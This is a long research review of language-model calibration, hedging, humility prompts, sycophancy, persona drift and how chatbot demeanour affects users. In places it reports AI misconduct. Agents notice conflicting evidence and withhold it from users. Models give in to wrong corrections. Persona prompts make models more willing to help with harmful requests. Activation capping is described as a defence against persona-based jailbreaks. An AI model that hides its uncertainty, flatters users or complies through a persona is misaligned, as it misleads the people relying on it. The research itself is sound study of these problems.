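A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

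ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n* is the total number of answers and *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*, so larger groups count for more.

Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Whatever the prompt, it gets 45 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones right, an accuracy of 70 percent.

| Prompt | Confidence, easy questions | Confidence, hard questions | Average confidence | ECE |
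|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demeanour instruction | 95% | 85% | 90% | 20 points |
| Humble about everything | 75% | 65% | 70% | 15 points |
| Humble about the hard questions | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0 points |

The second prompt lowers every estimate by 20 points. This makes average confidence equal to accuracy, but the estimates are too low for the easy questions and still too high for the hard ones. They also separate easy questions from hard ones no better than before, so they would give a user no extra help in deciding which answers to check. The third row is closer to humility in the philosophers' sense, which involves attention to particular limitations.

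### Expert and layman personas

A persona can change stated confidence while accuracy stays roughly the same. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions ranged from high-school to expert level and came in groups of ten. The models answered them as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they estimated how many answers would be correct.

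All three models gave higher estimates for the expert and lower ones for the layman, although their accuracy changed little. The researchers compared each persona with the model's estimate for itself:

overplacement = (confidence as persona − accuracy as persona) − (confidence as itself − accuracy as itself)

If a model predicts that it will get 7 questions out of 10 right and gets 6, but predicts 9 for the expert and again gets 6, the score is 3 − 1, or 2 questions out of 10. In every model, the scores were positive for experts and negative for laymen. The paper shows their sizes only in charts.

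The wording of the confidence prompt limits what this result shows. The prompt described a third person, "A", as an expert in the subject and asked how many questions A could answer. The model was therefore predicting someone else's score, and it is reasonable to expect a physicist to do better than a layman at physics.

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, in which they gave the models a race, gender and age and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude underestimated how many they could answer in every demographic role, and more so as women than as men, while their accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. This is better evidence that a persona can change a model's stated confidence in its own answers, though Xu and colleagues did not instruct the models to be humble.

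How researchers ask for confidence can also greatly affect the answer. On 100 short factual questions, GPT-4o reported 87 percent confidence on average when it gave its answer and its confidence together, and got 31 percent right. When it estimated its score separately, without answering, it predicted 25 percent, and its actual score was 36 percent. Any comparison of arrogant and humble prompts would need to ask for confidence in the same way under both.

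Giving a model an expert role doesn't seem to add much expertise. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles. It found only small overall differences in quality but substantial changes in how the answers communicated expertise.

### Do hedges mark the wrong answers?

Hedging is useful if a model hedges more when it is likely to be wrong. Without special instructions, models do this only weakly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for unhedged answers. A hedge therefore indicated a higher risk of error, but the lack of one gave little assurance that an answer was right.

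Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared a model's wording with its consistency. They had the model answer the same question 20 more times and checked how many of those answers supported each claim in the original. If 12 did, the model's internal confidence in the claim was 0.6. A model judge then scored how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer with *N* claims is:

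faithfulness = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

A flat statement of the claim above has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.6. A tentative version with a decisiveness of 0.6 scores 1. Doubtful wording raises the score only when the model's answers vary. The score doesn't measure accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times.

Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over different levels of internal confidence, so a model couldn't do well by sounding sure about everything. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and often sounded almost completely certain when their answers were inconsistent. The best prompt for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

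They then combined a basic instruction to express uncertainty with other techniques, including a prompt that gave the model a shy and bashful personality. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a modest manner makes hedging more accurate.

| Model | Basic instruction | With shy personality | With detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
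| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The shy personality helped one model, made two worse and left two unchanged. Detailed instructions about uncertainty did at least as well in every case. Shyness is not exactly the same as humility, but the result suggests that developers who want useful hedges should describe when to hedge instead of relying on a personality.

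Under a prompt in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), the model should hedge "if you are uncertain about your answer". The humble prompt in the political experiment has no such condition, so a model could follow it by admitting the limits of its knowledge in every reply, much as IBM's Socrates hedged the definition of a palindrome.

A model can learn humble phrases as etiquette. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese literature, in which speakers often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed and confident answer. The model used uncertainty markers at a rate of 8.3 percent on familiar kinds of question but only 3.5 percent on unfamiliar ones, where it tended to invent things. The paper calls the result suggestive, because it rests on seven snapshots of a single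 training run.

### When sources conflict

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, looked for humility in what a model does as well as in its wording. They studied agents, systems in which a language model uses tools such as web search over many steps. They define epistemic humility as a willingness to recognise, act on and communicate uncertainty, and measure three behaviours:

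- **Identify:** the agent notices a specific conflict or gap in its information while working.
- **Solve:** it then makes a new attempt to settle the matter, such as another search, and finishes with an answer.
- **Escalate:** if its answer is wrong, the final message tells the user about a specific uncertainty.

Escalation requires the agent to be specific, for example by naming a disagreement between sources or giving an alternative answer. A general remark such as "this may be wrong" does not count, which makes the standard stricter than the codebook's label for recognising limitations.

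In one test, agents received two passages that contradicted each other. All four agents with results scored more than 30 points lower in accuracy than they did with two consistent passages. In three harder tests, the agents researched questions on which their underlying model was confidently wrong, so that the evidence they found could contradict the model.

Agents often noticed a conflict but didn't tell the user. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90 out of 100 for identifying conflicts on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, but none of its wrong final answers acknowledged one. On another test, GAIA, OpenHands, an agent running on GPT-5, answered 51 percent of the conflict questions correctly but scored zero for all three behaviours. Across agents and tests, higher accuracy tended to go with less escalation. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary benchmarks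 may encourage this, since an agent can earn a point by guessing but not by admitting ignorance.

They then added a humility instruction to the system prompt, which told the agent to consider whether the evidence supported a different conclusion, name any conflict, and state any remaining uncertainty, while still giving a final answer. The table shows the effect on four of the five agents in MoNaCo, a test whose questions require information from many documents. The control questions are those where the model was confidently right or had no strong belief.

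| Underlying model | Wrong answers that admit uncertainty | Accuracy, conflict questions | Accuracy, control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% | 50.2% → 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% | 14.0% → 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% | 42.4% → 29.5% |
| Nemotron 8B | 38.8% → 38.8% | 30.2% → 11.1% | 29.0% → 10.5% |

Three of these agents became much more open about uncertainty, so they could already express it. But all four became less accurate, including on the control questions, where the instruction had less to correct. Results on the other two tests were more mixed, and accuracy sometimes rose. Some of the GAIA figures are based on as few as 11 questions.

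The increase in escalation doesn't prove that the agents became more sensitive to evidence. The measure counts only wrong answers, so it can't show how often the agents also raised doubts about right ones. An agent that reported a conflict in every answer would get a perfect score.

### Overconfidence in debate

Unlike a factual question, a political argument usually has no answer that a researcher can check. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) avoids this problem by asking models to predict whether they will win a debate. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances should add up to 100 percent and average 50, whoever has the better case.

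Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate six policy motions in three rounds, with 60 debates in each set-up. After each speech, the model stated its chance of winning, and in most set-ups its opponent couldn't see the figure. The table gives average confidence.

| Set-up | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
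| Two copies, with a statement that the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Two copies, with each side's confidence visible to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

The models' confidence rose as they read more of the opposing case. In 61.7 percent of the debates between different models, both sides finished at least 75 percent sure of winning. The AI judges favoured the side opposing the motion about 70 percent of the time, so 50 percent may not have been the right estimate for each speaker, but this doesn't explain why the two sides' estimates added up to so much more than 100 percent.

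For comparison, human college debaters in an earlier study put their chances at about 65 percent on average, but their estimates varied far more.

Nobody instructed these models to be arrogant, so overconfidence was their default behaviour in a debate. A chatbot arguing with a person about immigration might become more certain in the same way, though it has no contest to win. The figures are predictions of victory, so they don't show whether the speeches sounded more certain.

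Telling models that their odds of winning were 50 percent corrected their opening estimate, but their confidence still rose by 7 points. When prompted to think through why they would win and why their opponent could, models still started high, at 67.0 percent, but their confidence rose only 3 points, to 70.1 percent. Combining the two prompts might do better, but the paper reports no such test.

### Humility or giving in?

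A humble model should accept good corrections, but it risks accepting bad ones too, which is a form of sycophancy. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) separates two requirements: a model should keep its answer under mere pressure and change it when the evidence changes. A stubborn model can meet the first requirement but fail the second.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured both in seven models. A simulated user pushed each model towards a wrong answer on questions it had got right, and towards the right answer on questions it had got wrong. They analysed the results with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes:

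*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is how often the model gives in when the user is right, and *F* is how often it gives in when the user is wrong. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 16 percent about −1. A higher *d′* means the model distinguishes better between good and bad corrections, and a higher *c* means it is less likely to give in to either kind.

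Suppose a model gives in to 84 percent of users who are right and 50 percent of users who are wrong. Its *d′* is 1 and its *c* is −0.5. A developer adds an instruction to stand firm, and the figures fall to 50 and 16 percent. The model now resists most bad corrections, but it also rejects half of the good ones. Its *c*, which measures its reluctance to give in, has risen to 0.5, while its *d′*, which measures how well it tells good corrections from bad ones, is still 1.

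Basta and colleagues found much the same with a real instruction, which told models to change an answer only if a re-check or checkable evidence supported the change. The instruction mainly affected how readily the models gave in, and made only one of the seven better at telling good corrections from bad. Without it, only the two GPT-6 models did this well. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't check, five models gave in more readily and four became worse at telling good corrections from bad. More forceful wording from the user made little difference.

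Resistance to users can also come with resistance to evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) presented models with claims, half of them correct, that contradicted the models' answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21 percent of the time when it came from the user and 27 percent when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 percent. Opus was hard to persuade whoever made the claim, which helps explain why it looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet. System prompts against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt claims from either source, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the leading models.

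These instructions were meant to make models firmer. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an instruction to be humbler. Receptiveness means showing a willingness to engage with an opposing view by hedging, acknowledging the other person's perspective and emphasising points of agreement. It overlaps heavily with the codebook's humble labels.

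Each model judged quarrels from Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. It judged each quarrel twice, once as the user's own story and once as a neutral third-person account. A deference score of 0.5 means the change of viewpoint made no overall difference, and a higher score means the model blamed the user less when the user told the story.

| Model | Default | Instructed to be receptive | Answers first, then rewords |
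|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The instruction to be receptive changed both models' conclusions as well as their wording, moving their verdicts modestly towards the user. This shift in verdicts almost disappeared when a model first wrote its answer and then used a tool to reword it more receptively, although the final text was still much more receptive than the default. A developer who wants a humble manner without softer judgements could use this two-step method.

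Isley and colleagues also found that some common tests of sycophancy penalise a receptive tone. When they had a model rewrite human comments to be more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases, but the comments' sycophancy scores rose sharply. Researchers who used these tests on a humble chatbot might therefore mistake polite disagreement for giving in.

Prompts about accuracy may reduce sycophancy more than prompts about tone. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) measured how several prompts affected accuracy and sycophancy. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, avoided sycophancy in 3.7 percent of cases by default. The best prompt, "Accuracy First", raised this to 22.8 percent.

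### Plain answers and hedged ones

The argument for plain answers is strongest when the model is right. A needless "perhaps" makes a true statement less useful, and if every answer contains one, readers can't use it to tell which answers are doubtful. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), misplaced hedges cut people's acceptance of correct answers from 87 to 49 percent, while hedges placed only on wrong answers cut acceptance of wrong answers from 59 to 34 percent.

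*The Polite Liar* argues that models should hedge, because a model that answers people is taking part in communication and is responsible for how it presents its claims. A humble model would therefore match the confidence it expresses to the strength of its grounds, and would not write three paragraphs of speculation about something it knew little about.

Someone who favours plain answers could accept all of this, since it calls for doubt only where it is justified. The disagreement matters in practice because models are poor at identifying their own errors. A developer must accept either some unmarked errors or some needless doubts, and the better choice depends on how much harm an error would do. A tourist asking about the height of a tower can tolerate an occasional confident mistake, but a patient asking about a dose probably can't.

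Political conversation adds another difficulty because it mixes claims that evidence can settle with judgements that it can't. A model can be well or badly calibrated about whether rent control reduced the supply of flats in a particular city, but not about whether tenants' security is worth that reduction. On the second question, "I think" marks the statement as an opinion, and a model could use it every time without hedging too much.

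## Whether the demeanour lasts through a conversation

A chatbot that begins a conversation arrogantly may sound like an ordinary assistant fifty messages later, even though its system prompt hasn't changed. This gradual loss of an assigned persona over a long conversation is called persona drift. It affects any product in which people talk to one character for a long time, and any experiment that needs a "humble" chatbot to stay humble to the end. The exchanges in the political experiment were short, which probably limited the drift.

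None of the studies below tested whether a model keeps following an instruction to be arrogant or humble through a long conversation. They tested other instructions, a set of fictional characters that includes the conceited Gaston, and students with symptoms of ADHD, so any conclusions about arrogance or humility are inferences.

### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure drift. (This is not the team that removed the impolite persona from three models.) They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One might be told to reply only in French, and the other to be very happy and respond with lots of joy.

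Each conversation lasted eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. The researchers then replaced the partner's message in every round with a test question, such as what the chatbot does in London as a tourist, and had the chatbot answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French. The hundred system prompts covered languages, answer formats, multiple-choice replies, facts to remember and characters. The published example closest to a demeanour instruction tells the chatbot to be joyful.

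In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, followed its own prompt less and less as each one went on. It also gradually began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Li and colleagues also tested a partner with no system prompt, and concluded from the results that the partner's instruction did not cause the drift. Both models are now old, so the speed of the decline is of historical interest, but much newer models also drift.

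### Attention to the system prompt

The proposed cause is that the system prompt gets less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Before a language model writes a token, it draws information from the earlier tokens through components called attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1, so the total weight on the system prompt, π, is the prompt's share of that head's attention.

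Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that one attention head in a smaller Llama 2 model gave to the prompt over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the chatbot was writing a reply but dropped sharply between replies. Length alone would not produce this pattern. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10 percent of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 5 percent in a 2,000-token one, and the share would fall steadily during replies too.

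They explain the steps with a simplified mathematical model in which the chatbot's own words produce activations that stay close to those of the system prompt, while the other speaker's words can produce activations in new directions. On this account, the prompt weakens mainly because of the other speaker's text.

As they acknowledge, the measurements show only that attention and obedience fall together. They then tested a remedy called split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π*ᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total stays at 1. If *k* is 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

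Split-softmax made Llama 2 follow its prompt more consistently, though stronger settings lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped. It was less effective than split-softmax early in the conversation but more effective later.

The success of split-softmax makes the attention theory more plausible but doesn't prove it, because more attention to an instruction might help a model follow it even if something else had caused the lapse.

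### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the roles of Gaston and seven other characters. The conversations ran just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 percent of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

In one kind of conversation, a scripted user interviewed the character about topics like its childhood, work and favourite food. In the other, the user asked questions that real people had asked chatbots, including requests for a shortbread recipe and a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The questions didn't depend on the character's answers, so the user would ask the next one even if Gaston had just insulted them.

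To see how the length of a conversation affects a model, researchers need to test it at several points along the way. Holding a new conversation for every test question would be far too expensive, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues saved each long conversation and reused its opening stretches, or prefixes. They chose the cutting points with this formula:

*kᵢ* = ⌊*i* × *t* / (*n* − 1)⌋

Here *t* is the number of rounds, *n* is the number of prefixes, *i* runs from 0 to *n* − 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 102 rounds and ten prefixes, the prefixes end after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds. The researchers then put each prefix in front of the same test questions. They could thus compare Gaston's answer to a question after 34 rounds with the answer to the same question after none, and any difference would come from the conversation in between.

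They also had a model judge score the replies within the conversations from 1 to 5 in three respects:

- **Knowledge:** whether the reply fits the character's background.
- **Style:** whether its content, tone and way of dealing with people reflect the character's personality and values.
- **Consistency:** whether it avoids slips such as a mention of being a language model.

On a sample of 50 replies, the judge gave the same score as one of the researchers 64 percent of the time and came within a point 94 percent of the time.

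All three scores fell as the conversations went on. In the task conversations, they were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the drop became significant only in the final rounds. This difference between tasks and interviews remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens, so the greater length of the task conversations does not fully explain it. Even the longest conversation fitted within the models' context windows, so exceeding them did not cause the decline.

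This suggests that a prompted demeanour fades partly because of what the user asks, not only because the conversation gets longer. An interviewer's questions keep cueing the model to play Gaston, while a request for shortbread cues it to act as a helpful assistant.

In personality interviews, the models drifted away from their characters and towards how the same models behaved with no persona. The traits measured included agreeableness, whose definition includes modesty "as opposed to arrogance". But modesty is only one of agreeableness's six parts, and the main results average over all the traits.

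The wording of the answers also became less distinctive over a conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used software to find word patterns that distinguish a character's answers from the default ones. When Gemini played Gaston, these patterns included "Magnificent" and the combination of "Gaston" and "fights", which comes from his catchphrase. The default answers had patterns such as "As an AI". After a full conversation, the software found 41 percent fewer distinctive patterns than at the start (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 46 percent).

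Gaston's results appear only in charts that average over the seven models, with no separate figures in the text. Even exact figures would not isolate his arrogance, because the scores cover both knowledge and style. A model playing Gaston would lose points for becoming considerate, but also for forgetting Belle, even if it kept sneering.

Larger models lost less of the persona, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones tested. Losing the persona also had some benefits. At first, models playing a character gave worse answers to general questions than the default did and were more likely to help with harmful requests. Both differences shrank as the persona faded.

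### Which conversations bring the default back

*The Assistant Axis* uses a model's activations to measure how close the model is to its default persona at any moment. It builds the axis like a persona vector, by contrasting the model's normal answers with its answers in many different roles. A high projection onto the axis means that the model is close to its usual assistant manner.

They then had simulated users talk to three open models for up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed near their default when they helped with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The paper calls this persona drift too, but these models had no system prompt and were leaving their default manner, whereas Gaston was returning to it.

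The content of the user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept models near the default. Emotional confessions, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away from it.

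In one conversation, an assigned persona faded in this way. The first message made Qwen 3 32B a dealer in inside information on shares, and the model started far from its default. Questions about the dealer's background moved it further away, while practical ones, such as how a hobby trader should do research, brought it back. By then the model refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

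This is consistent with the difference between interviews and tasks, and suggests that the demeanour need not fade steadily. A model playing an arrogant ticket clerk might sound like an ordinary assistant after a few practical questions, then become arrogant again when asked what it thinks of passengers. A test that measured its manner only during timetable enquiries would miss the return of the arrogance.

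The researchers also developed a way to hold a model near its default, called activation capping:

**h** ← **h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

Here **h** is the model's activation, **v** is the axis, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose **v** has length 1 and τ is 5. If the projection is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2**v** and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the formula leaves **h** unchanged.

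With the best settings, the researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. This reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get round the models' safety training by nearly 60 percent, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

A developer who wanted an arrogant character to last would not want this cap, because it pulls the model towards the default. If **v** were an arrogance vector, the same formula might instead stop the arrogance from falling below a chosen level, but the paper reports no test of this.

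### Does the other speaker's manner rub off?

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's ways of talking. If models do the same, an arrogant chatbot might become less arrogant with a courteous user, and a humble one less humble with a rude user. Grok was instructed to match the tone of other people's posts, but models may do something similar without being told to, as Llama 2's adoption of its partner's instruction suggests.

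The evidence is clearest for sentence structure. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) prompted 17 versions of GPT-4o to use language in different ways and paired each with every other. The pairs produced 124 usable conversations about what makes a day good. The researchers took grammatical structures from the second half of each conversation and checked whether the partner had used them in the first half, then made the same check against an unrelated conversation.

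For structures of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22 percent higher within the same conversation than between unrelated conversations. This comparison is important because two chatbots could become more alike just by returning to the same default. The same method gave about 26 percent for telephone calls between people.

Kandra and colleagues also followed a single pair of chatbots through 506 conversations and found that their sentences grew steadily more similar in structure, with the largest change at the start. This test had no comparison with unrelated conversations, so part of the result may be due to both chatbots returning to their default style. Neither test measured tone, and a chatbot can copy the structure of a polite sentence but use insulting words.

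*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examines something closer to demeanour, in a setting closer to that of the political experiment. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing for and the other against. The researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content and style of a text, to compare what the models wrote. When two copies of the same model debated, their texts ended up in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. The researchers call these regions attractors.

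They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards the place where its partner usually ended:

α = ((**m** − **s**) · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

**s** is where the model ends when it debates a copy of itself, **m** is where it ends with the new partner, and **v** runs from **s** to the partner's own end point. An α of 0 means the model did not move towards the partner, and an α of 1 means it moved the full length of **v**. If **s** is (0, 0), the partner's end point is (4, 0) and **m** is (2, 3), then α is 8/16, or 0.5. The model moved half the distance towards its partner's end point, but also 3 units sideways.

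The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, the most easily influenced model, and 0.27 for Claude Haiku, the least. Across 17 pairs, the partners ended 23.6 percent closer together than if each had debated a copy of itself. However, every model for which Ko and Geiping report both averages moved further sideways than towards its partner, so most of the change was not imitation.

Some of the transfer did concern manner. A model judge found that partners of Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, while partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering. If flattery can spread between speakers, courtesy and contempt might too. But no model in the study was told what demeanour to adopt, so the results describe models' default manners. A model told to be arrogant might resist its partner's influence better.

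The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models also tended to become more neutral, whichever side they had to argue, whereas Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout. An arrogant chatbot could become less absolutist in the same way. However, the models rated their own positions on a questionnaire, and such ratings are often a poor guide to what a model writes.

Models that talk to each other may also lose track of who said what. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) examines "echoing", in which one model gradually starts to mirror its partner. To prevent this, the paper relabels the conversation for each model, so that its own messages appear as "self" and the others as "partner". In tests with three models, this reduced drift in what the characters said about their concerns and emotions, and human reviewers found no remaining echoing.

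The characters in Luo and Laban's study also had settings for politeness, from formal to blunt, and for assertiveness, but the test questions did not cover either setting. Ordinary chatbot software marks which messages come from the user, so this kind of confusion presumably matters less when the other speaker is a person.

### Repetition, reminders and corrections

The simplest remedy for drift is to tell the model again how it should behave. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared several ways to do this in 1,200 conversations. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, all far newer than Llama 2. Each played a student with frequent or occasional ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend, and each speaker had 14 turns.

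After every four turns, all four models rated the latest stretch of conversation for 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3. The average ratings added up to a score between 0 and 54. The researchers tried three kinds of message:

- **Repetition:** the full persona description again.
- **Reminder:** two fixed sentences, beginning "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt".
- **Correction:** two to four new sentences from a monitoring model, which compared the latest ratings with those from the start and named the behaviour that had become too weak or too strong.

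They sent repetitions and reminders either at three fixed times or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting level. They sent corrections only when the score had moved that far. The model saw each message only while writing its next reply, and the friend never saw it.

| Message | Timing | Score after 4 turns | Score after 28 turns | Reduction in later rate of decline |
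|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Repetition | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Repetition | When the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | When the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Correction | When the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after turn 8, when the messages could begin to have an effect. In that period, the score fell by an average of 2.39 points every four turns without messages and 0.32 points with corrections. But the students without messages had already lost roughly 8 of their 20 points by then, which is why even the corrected students finished well below their starting score. A developer would probably do better to start the messages earlier.

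Sending repetitions and reminders only when the score moved gave no consistent advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. It didn't reduce the number of messages either, since it usually took more than three. The messages also had only a brief effect. Under the fixed schedule, the score hardly changed over stretches that included a message and fell by about five points over stretches without one, though that drop includes the steep early decline. Sending five messages instead of three helped only slightly.

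The success of the corrections suggests that a model may still have the description available but fail to apply it to the subject at hand. A correction applies the description for the model, which a reminder such as "Remember your persona" doesn't do. However, the corrections were also the only messages that drew on the recent conversation, the ratings and a second model's help, and the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

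The 87 percent may also reflect coaching to the test rather than a more convincing character, because the monitoring model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. The judges' scores agreed closely, but the judges were the same four models that played the students, and no human ratings confirmed their scores.

A falling score might not always mean drift. A student who has already described losing her homework may move on to something else, and the judges, who saw only the latest four turns, could then miss the earlier description. A real student would not display every symptom constantly, and the same applies to demeanour, since an arrogant person doesn't insult someone in every sentence.

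The method would be easy to adapt, because the codebook from the political experiment is already a list of behaviours. If the humble ticket clerk stopped asking questions, a reminder would tell him to be humble, whereas a correction might say, "You have given the last three passengers directions without asking where they were going. Ask this one before you answer." With an arrogant clerk, the monitor could detect that he was still dogmatic but no longer scornful.

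### Which demeanour should fade faster?

Arrogance will probably fade faster than humility in most conversations. This is an inference from other personas, based mainly on the finding that models drift back towards their default. If that default is already fairly humble, as Zeng and colleagues' tests suggest, an arrogant chatbot would change much more than a humble one.

The activation measurements in *The Assistant Axis* are consistent with this. "Narcissist" and "zealot" were among the roles least like the default in two of the three models, and "petty" was among the least similar traits. The most similar traits included "calm" in one model and "patient" and "diplomatic" in another. "Arrogant" and "humble" are in neither group, so their distances from the default are unknown.

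Leins and colleagues left out students with mild symptoms and models with no assigned persona because earlier work had found little drift in them. Personas close to the default may therefore be more stable. But the lack of drift could partly be because a score that starts near zero has little room to fall.

The three arrogant behaviours may fade at different rates. Condescension and tribalistic language should fade first, because they seem the least like an ordinary assistant's behaviour. Absolutism may last longer. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, models with no instruction to be arrogant grew more confident of winning from one speech to the next, so an arrogant chatbot in a political argument might become less insulting but no less sure of itself. A hostile user could also keep the chatbot contemptuous, if models copy a user's manner as they copy sentence structure.

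The chatbot's earlier insults would also remain in the conversation as examples for it to continue. They are unlikely to be enough to prevent drift, because the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study lost their style even with all their earlier replies still in the conversation.

A chatbot's humility could fade without anyone noticing. The chatbot might stop admitting the limits of its knowledge, which philosophers consider the central part of humility, but its replies would still be labelled humble if it kept asking questions and saying "I think", as many chatbots do by default.

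The neutral prompt might be the least stable of the three, because it forbids the questions and admissions of doubt that are normal for an assistant. If the neutral chatbot followed the prompt less closely as the conversation went on, it would start to sound humble. A long experiment that compared the neutral and humble conditions only at the end could then find almost no difference, even if the humble instruction had made a clear difference at the start.

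## How arrogant and humble chatbots affect the people who talk to them

In an experiment by D'Alonzo and colleagues, people who argued about politics with arrogant chatbots wrote slightly more arrogant comments than people who argued with neutral ones. The evidence that humble chatbots make people humbler is weaker. Other experiments varied authority, confidence or hedging instead of arrogance, and several found that a chatbot's manner affects people's opinions of it differently from how it affects their behaviour.

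### Design of the political experiment

D'Alonzo and colleagues recruited 513 American social media users through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, using quotas to match the country's spread of political views. Participants first gave their opinions on abortion, climate change and immigration. The software assigned each person the topic on which their view was most extreme, then showed them two Reddit-style posts that argued the other side. They had to write at least two comments on each post. After each comment, one of the ten chatbot characters replied, and the participant could respond.

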